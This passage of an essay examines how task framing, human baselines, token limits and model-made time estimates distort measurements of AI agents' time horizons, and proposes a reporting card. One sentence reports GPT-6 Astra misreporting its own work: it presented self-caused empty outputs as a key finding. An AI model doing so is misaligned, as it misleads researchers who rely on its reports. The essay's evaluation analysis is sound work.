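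Chat users can split a job into parts, check each answer and ask for another attempt. This can raise the measured horizon, but the model is not five times as capable in chat. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours under the constant-hazard model, and a user wants eight hours of work done. If the user assigns the whole job at once, the agent succeeds 2^(−8/2), or 6.25%, of the time. If the user splits it into four two-hour parts and allows three independent attempts at each, every part succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the whole job succeeds 59% of the time. An analyst who counted this as one eight-hour task would calculate a horizon of more than ten hours.

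That figure measures the user and the agent together. The calculation also assumes that the user recognizes a bad answer, but doesn't count the skill and time this takes. METR's definition is based on how much serial labour the AI replaces, but here the person does the planning and checking.

Users also supply context and increasingly store it for reuse. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable sets of instructions for complex workflows. A team that writes down its procedures as skills adds some of its tacit knowledge to the task description, which may make its agents' time horizon appear longer.

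Usage data also depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. Suppose half of all eight-hour jobs are routine, with an 80% chance of success, and half are unusual, with a 10% chance. The average success rate across all of them would be 45%, but if users delegate only the routine ones, the recorded rate will be 80%. People have more reason to be selective about long jobs, because a failure wastes more of their time. Selection can therefore raise the recorded success rate on long tasks, the part of the curve from which a horizon is extrapolated. API customers also select tasks, since they build software around those they expect to automate well. METR (2026) notes that usage data is plentiful and covers a wide range of tasks, but typically suffers from selection effects.

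Errors in the estimated task lengths flatten the curve further. If Claude estimates five hours for a one-hour task, a success on that task counts as a success at five hours, while underestimates add failures at the short end. Claude also judged whether the work succeeded, so lenient grading could raise the whole curve.

An estimator also has to decide what counts as the task. The research group Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into the public repository of Codex, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. In a small but growing share of cases, the models estimated that a contributor's work from a single day would take more than 24 hours to reproduce. Reproducing a finished change is easier than deciding what to build and discarding failed versions, so the estimates may leave out part of the original job. The study also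 counts only merged changes, so it has no failures from which to calculate a success rate.

In Johnston and colleagues' data, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The same limit applies to this figure, since it measures what people ask for. It could have risen because users trusted the agents more or because the agents produced better results.

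### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines work that the company's researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) relays the estimated shares of this work that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
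| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. With the geometric midpoint of each range and METR's curve at a slope of 1, both March figures give about 51 minutes, and the October figures give 2.4 and 3.0 hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 3.8 to 4.6 months, close to METR's own figure of 131 days (4.3 months). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Progress was faster than these figures suggest if researchers moved on to harder requests as the agents improved, and slower if they learned which requests to avoid.

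Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, nine to eleven times as long as the October figures imply. Whoever estimated the human effort at OpenAI had to picture a particular worker. If that worker was a colleague who knows the company's code, the task lengths are in an insider's time, and a tenfold gap in how long insiders and newcomers take would explain the whole difference. If it was a newcomer, the difference must have another cause, perhaps vaguer requests, a stricter definition of completion or the choice of models.

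The people who wrote the requests knew the projects and had probably learned what the agents needed to be told, which should raise the success rate compared with a stranger's requests. But researchers can correct the agent later, so they have less reason than a benchmark builder to spell everything out, which should lower it. A completion rate cannot show which effect is stronger.

Success rates varied widely with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Part of this difference may come from task length, which was not the same for the two rates.

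In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart are wrong. Naam calculates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on the benchmark scale as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from each model's score on an index of many benchmarks, which adds error. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal work.

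That figure is surprisingly short. METR's curve with a slope of 1 would put the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 36 to 46 minutes, so OpenAI's agents must fail on short tasks more often than this curve predicts. One possible reason is that some real requests cannot succeed, because the data do not exist or the idea does not work. If 15% of requests were impossible, to take an invented number, an agent would have to complete 94% of the feasible ones to succeed at 80% overall, and the October figures would put its 80% horizon at only 12 to 15 minutes. Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, so a large gap between benchmark and real-work horizons at 80% could come mostly from what people ask for. Either way, Naam's broader point that benchmark horizons do not carry over to ordinary work holds for someone deciding what to delegate.

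### Work without a clear goal

Many research tasks cannot be scored with a test written in advance, and METR's November update included several of them. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

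Task length alone is unlikely to explain these weaknesses, because designing an evaluation may take days but reading and scoring one argument need not take long. In both tasks, the model gets no signal along the way that it is going wrong. A time horizon measured on software tasks with tests is therefore a poor guide even to short tasks without such feedback.

Missing context could also explain part of the result on evaluation design. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have, which ideas they have dropped and what they need next. A skilled outsider given the same brief might also produce nothing METR would use. Only a comparison with such outsiders would show how much of the failure comes from poor judgment and how much from the framing. The philosophy task, by contrast, has human scores to compare with.

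When success is a matter of judgment, disagreement among the judges also limits the score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It used 92 pairs on which researchers held strong views after discussing their disagreements. Even so, a human researcher is estimated to agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A perfect score is therefore not a realistic target, much as maintainers accepted only 68% of SWE-bench's own human patches. An evaluator who wanted a 50% horizon from such data would first have to decide what counts as success for a person.

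The pass mark matters just as much for ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context for themselves, and the researchers graded the results by the standards they set for colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Their work would score much lower under METR's method, which gives each task a single pass or fail, because Epoch AI would reject or revise work of that quality from an employee.

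Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to pick up a style from examples or use judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The program had run as instructed, and a test that checked only for completed output could have passed it, but a researcher who knew the experiment's purpose would have seen the mistake.

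## Proposals for making task framing comparable

The time horizons of OpenAI's agents and the models on METR's new suite seemed to differ about tenfold, and part of that gap may exist only because the estimators had different workers in mind. Evaluators and critics have suggested several ways to make such numbers comparable. Some need only fuller reporting, while others need new measurements of how long people take or a different calculation.

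### Describing the reference person

The easiest remedy is to state whose time the human time represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, shows how this could be done. Under the standard, developers should report how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. They should also report what resources these people could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference.

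None of these details is specific to chemistry, and an evaluator already knows most of them. But when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, the reports gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

For a time horizon, the list also needs an entry for context. METR's phrase "low or no prior context" is helpful but imprecise, since it covers both a contractor who opened the repository that morning and a new hire in their second week. METR also notes that its software contractors have more experience than its machine-learning and cybersecurity baseliners, so an hour of human time reflects a somewhat different level of experience in each field.

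The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, described the reference person much more fully. This person is a median AI researcher who knows the standard software libraries but has never seen the task, and who works alone without AI assistance. They can search the internet and experiment for as long as necessary on a graphics card like the one that runs the final program, but they cannot see the test data and may submit only five solutions.

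Such a description lets a reader spot differences that a single number hides. For example, METR's baseliners on RE-Bench could use AI tools, which should make their times, and the resulting horizons, shorter than those based on WeirdML's imagined researcher. But nobody timed such a researcher, because WeirdML's creator could not afford to, so the description defines the human time but doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. It also doesn't give a way to convert that researcher's time into a specialist's.

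### Timing people at each level of information

Converting time horizons between framings requires measurements. CyberGym and BountyBench already give agents several levels of information, and an evaluator could time people at each level and publish a separate horizon for each. Someone who has solved a task with a hint can't start fresh on it without one, so each level of a task needs different people.

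This takes many attempts because people vary so much in speed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis estimated that one person's speed typically differs from another's by a factor of 2.3. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about 12 successful attempts at each level to detect that a hint halves the time people take on a single task (a difference of two standard errors). About half of METR's attempts on its longer tasks failed, so comparing two levels on one task could take nearly 50 attempts. Spreading a similar number of attempts over many tasks would give the average effect for a suite, as long as the hint saves roughly the same share of time on each task. METR used more than 800 attempts in its original paper, so measuring the average effect for a suite is feasible, but measuring the effect on every task in it is not.

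Computer security is an obvious place to try this, since a description of a flaw can remove most of the search for it. Two groups have measured time horizons there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assigns an expert completion time to each task in a suite where agents must find and exploit weaknesses. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts attempted over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. AISI does not state what instructions, hints or tools the experts had, so readers cannot tell whether experts and agents faced the same task.

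AISI gave the agents a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The limit makes models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

Results from Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, show how much a token limit can matter. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million increased a leading model's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that pace, the increase from the larger budget equals about ten months of progress. Timing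 a person involves no equivalent of a token limit, so a report that describes only the human side leaves out a large part of the framing.

The Lyptus study also shows how the choice of reference person can affect a whole field's horizon estimates. It grew out of Sean Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), which put the best models' horizon at six minutes in June 2025. Many of the tasks in Peters's study came from security competitions, where the available human time was often "first blood", the time the first team took to solve the problem. In the discussion of that study, a reader pointed out that this is the fastest group's time, whereas other human times describe a typical expert. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

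*Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) proposed paying a security professional for time estimates and checking them against first-blood times where possible. Peters and Jack Payne also planned to run each task three to five times instead of once and to add real vulnerabilities from CyberGym to the competition puzzles. The resulting study drew on ten professionals and reported a horizon of about three hours, roughly thirty times the earlier figure. About nine months of progress at a 5.7-month doubling time would explain only a threefold increase. The newest models may have improved faster, but the new human times and tasks probably account for a good part of the rest.

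Timing humans separately under each framing would give a sound time horizon for each, but the horizons would still differ. Giving humans and agents the same hints does not remove the difference when agents are better at one stage of the work than another, so an evaluator would have several correct horizons to report.

### Comparing agents with people's success rates

METR uses the same 50% success threshold at every task length, although its human baseliners did worse than that on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the baseliners. It uses a success curve for the baseliners like the one METR fits for each agent, and defines the human-relative horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross, beyond which the agent succeeds less often than the baseliners do.

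The baseliners' curve reaches 50% at 98 minutes, which is the human time horizon by METR's usual definition. GPT-5's curve reaches 50% at 137 minutes but falls more steeply, and the two curves cross at about 4.5 hours. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

This method handles unclear instructions well. In the earlier example of an unclear one-hour task, the agent's horizon shrank because the human completion time excluded people who misread the instructions. Comparing success rates includes those people, so the unclear wording would not change the agent's success rate relative to the human rate. But a hint that removes the stage agents are worst at would still raise the agent's success rate relative to people's.

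METR has put little weight on its baseliners' success rates because, according to the essay, the baseliners lacked proper incentives to finish long tasks. METR also left failed attempts out of its human times because people often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task. If so, the 98-minute figure reflects how long METR's contractors persisted as much as what skilled people can do.

The essay accepts that these baselines are weak, but argues that imperfect human data are a better standard than a fixed success rate with no known link to human performance. On its human curve, people have only about a 3% chance of completing a one-month task, so requiring a 50% success rate from an AI would hold it to a standard that people don't meet. The 3% figure evidently assumes a month of 720 hours; for a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7%.

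A more serious weakness is that the crossing point can be extremely unstable. Let h and β be the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and h_P and β_P the same quantities for people. Setting the two curves equal gives the crossing length t*:

log t* = (β log h − β_P log h_P) / (β − β_P)

When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors greatly change the result. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is 0.38 for people and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, in the essay. If Opus 4.5's slope were 0.41 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the human-relative horizon would be more than 900 times shorter.

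The result depends just as heavily on how well the baseliners perform. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded 50% of the time, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. The essay warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and calls for better baselines. Its forecast for when AI overtakes people at every task length changes much less, from September 2026 with the measured baseline to late December 2026 with the stronger one.

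One commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from unexpectedly poor performance on short tasks. This is plausible, because failures on short tasks flatten the curve and bring its slope closer to the human one. The commenter also found no consistent trend in the models' slopes before Opus 4.5. The essay's author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models showed a statistically significant but noisy upward trend.

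Evaluators could keep the useful part of this proposal by publishing people's success rates beside the agents' for each range of task lengths. This would reveal tasks that people also fail, without relying on the point where two uncertain curves cross.

### Adding framing to the statistical model

If agents attempt the same tasks with different amounts of information, a statistical model can estimate how much the information matters. The item-response model by Nguyen and Fithian explains a task's difficulty by its human time and its task family. A natural extension, which they did not fit, adds a term for the framing. For agent j attempting task i in framing c:

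log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β(f(log t_ic) + u_i + δ_c + w_jc)

The agent's ability α_j, the weight β and the function f are as before. The human time t_ic now depends on the framing as well as the task. The term u_i covers whatever else makes the task easy or hard. The new terms are δ_c, the framing's average effect on agents beyond its effect on human time, and w_jc, which allows some agents to benefit more than others from the framing.

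One framing, such as the bare fault report, serves as the reference, and both new terms are set to zero for it. If a hint has a δ_c of zero, it makes the work easier for agents by as much as the shorter human time predicts. For an average agent, the effects of giving the same hint to people and to the agent then cancel. A negative δ_c means that the hint helps agents more than it helps people.

The agent's horizon h_jc in framing c is the human time at which a typical task gives even odds:

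f(log h_jc) = α_j/β − δ_c − w_jc

If f is a straight line with a slope of one, the framing multiplies the horizon by e^(−δ_c − w_jc). In the two-stage example, naming the faulty function raised the horizon on METR's curve from 26 minutes to 145, a factor of 5.6. The sum of δ_c and w_jc would then be about −1.7. An evaluator who had estimated these terms could convert a horizon measured with the function named into one measured without it.

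The estimate depends on how framings are assigned to tasks. If benchmark builders add hints to their hardest tasks, the estimate will mix the effect of the hints with the difficulty of the tasks. Running the same tasks in every framing solves this, because u_i is then the same on both sides of the comparison. Assigning framings at random also works on average, but needs more tasks. Estimating how individual agents respond to framing requires several agents to attempt each one. These responses can differ, as the ranking of agents on BountyBench changed when they received the full report.

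CyberGym and BountyBench could supply the agents' half of these data, but not the human times at each level.

The equation also assumes that a hint changes difficulty by the same amount on a five-minute task as on a ten-hour one. The timings of newcomers and maintainers suggest otherwise, at least for people, since knowing the project seemed to save a much larger share of the time on short tasks. An evaluator could let δ_c vary with task length, but this would require even more data.

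### Estimating human time with language models

Asking an AI model how long a task would take a person costs almost nothing, and the evaluator can specify any person and any framing in the prompt. But the model's estimate may not change correctly when the specified person or framing changes.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) mainly study whether agents can predict and control their own running time. In a preliminary experiment with 4,100 fresh sessions, they also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

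Minor changes in wording had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by 3%. The estimates therefore depend more on whether the prompt refers to a person or an AI than on its exact wording. The experiment did not compare a newcomer with a maintainer, the distinction that matters most for a time horizon. It also included no measured human times, so it does not show which estimates are accurate.

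Some answers suggest that the models had a different task in mind when estimating how long people would take. For a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast system for running programs in the Lua language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work) for a human. When asked about people, the models occasionally named the person who first did the work. An estimate based on the original project would include time spent designing the software, whereas the benchmark supplies a finished program to copy.

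Models are not especially good at predicting their own times either. In the main experiment, three agents forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks. Their typical errors ranged from a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1 to 3.8 for Sol, and most forecasts were too long. More information did not reliably improve the forecasts. In an earlier test, Sol's forecasts grew longer when it received documentation and could try out the program, so the information an estimator receives can also affect the estimate.

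WeirdML tested the method more fully, giving four models the detailed description of the reference person, the task, and examples of code that had reached various scores. The models' time estimates still sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing them, WeirdML's creator had also made estimates for three of the tasks. These were one third as long as the models' estimates for a score of 25%, and one eighth as long for a score of 95%.

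With the models' estimates, WeirdML horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. After the estimates were adjusted to match the creator's, the horizons were three to eight times shorter and the doubling time was 5.7 months. The adjustment affected the doubling time less than the horizons, as the earlier calculations would suggest, but still lengthened it by almost a fifth because the gap between the two sets of estimates grew with the target score. Without measured times for any of the tasks, we cannot tell which set is more accurate.

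Language models' estimates of task length are better suited to filling gaps in human timings than to replacing them. An evaluator could time people on a sample of tasks in each framing, use those times to correct the model's estimates, and rely on the corrected estimates for the remaining tasks. The sample would have to include long tasks, because an error that grows with task length distorts the time-horizon trend.

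### Defining the tasks the number covers

A horizon also depends on which tasks an evaluator chooses. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit by starting from a distribution of tasks, the population that a benchmark samples. Adding file locations to every task description changes that population, so horizons with and without the locations measure different things even if the bugs are the same.

In a 2025 study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, METR examined how much time horizons depend on the field of work. According to METR's summary, horizons also grew exponentially in the other fields, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a single average would describe few jobs well.

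In some fields, a time horizon may not be a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian note that Kwa and Cheng found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Framing has a larger effect on the horizon when task length is only weakly linked to success. Suppose a clearer prompt raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length. On METR's curve, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 if the slope is 1, but by a factor of 2.7 if the slope is 0.2. In a field where the link is weak, success rates for a few well-described types of task would be more informative than a horizon.

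The standard for success is also part of a task's definition. In an analysis by WeirdML's creator, GPT-5's time horizon was shorter for high target scores than for low ones when the two were fitted separately. The human time estimates should already account for the extra difficulty of high scores, so either the estimates were wrong or high scores are harder for AI than human time alone would indicate.

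AISI states such limits well in explaining one of its own results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task and provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. This explanation includes the success rate, the field and the agent's budget, and would be complete for most purposes if it also included what the experts knew and were given.

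### A report card for a bug-fixing task

An evaluator could put these details in a short table, or card, next to the horizon. The card below uses the invented two-stage example, in which a skilled newcomer needs an hour to find a fault and an hour to repair it. The card should include the scaffold because it often limits how long a task an agent can complete, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks.

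| Item | Fault report only | Fault report and location |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent received | Fault report, code, working environment | The same, plus the name of the faulty function |
| What the person received | The same as the agent | The same as the agent |
| Whom the evaluator timed | A skilled newcomer to the project | A skilled newcomer to the project |
| What the clock left out | Installing the software | Installing the software and finding the fault |
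| Standard for success | The project's tests pass | The project's tests pass |
| Scaffold and token limit | Identical in both columns | Identical in both columns |
| Human time | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Agent's success rate | 17.7% | 70.7% |
| 50% horizon, constant chance of failure | 48 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 50% horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 1 | 26 minutes | 145 minutes |
| Horizon in a maintainer's time | Not measured | Not measured |

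A real card would name the scaffold and the token limit. It would also give how many people tried, how many succeeded, and a confidence interval for each horizon. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks would need one card per framing rather than one per task.

The card also makes the accounting error from the worked example easy to catch. An evaluator who gave the agent the fault's location but kept the old human time would report a horizon of 240 minutes. The second column would then show a human time of 120 minutes beside a note that the timing excluded finding the fault, and a reader could see that the two entries conflict.

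The first column suits a team that forwards crash reports straight to an agent. The second suits a team whose engineers diagnose each fault before handing it over, as long as the team counts the hour they spend on the diagnosis.
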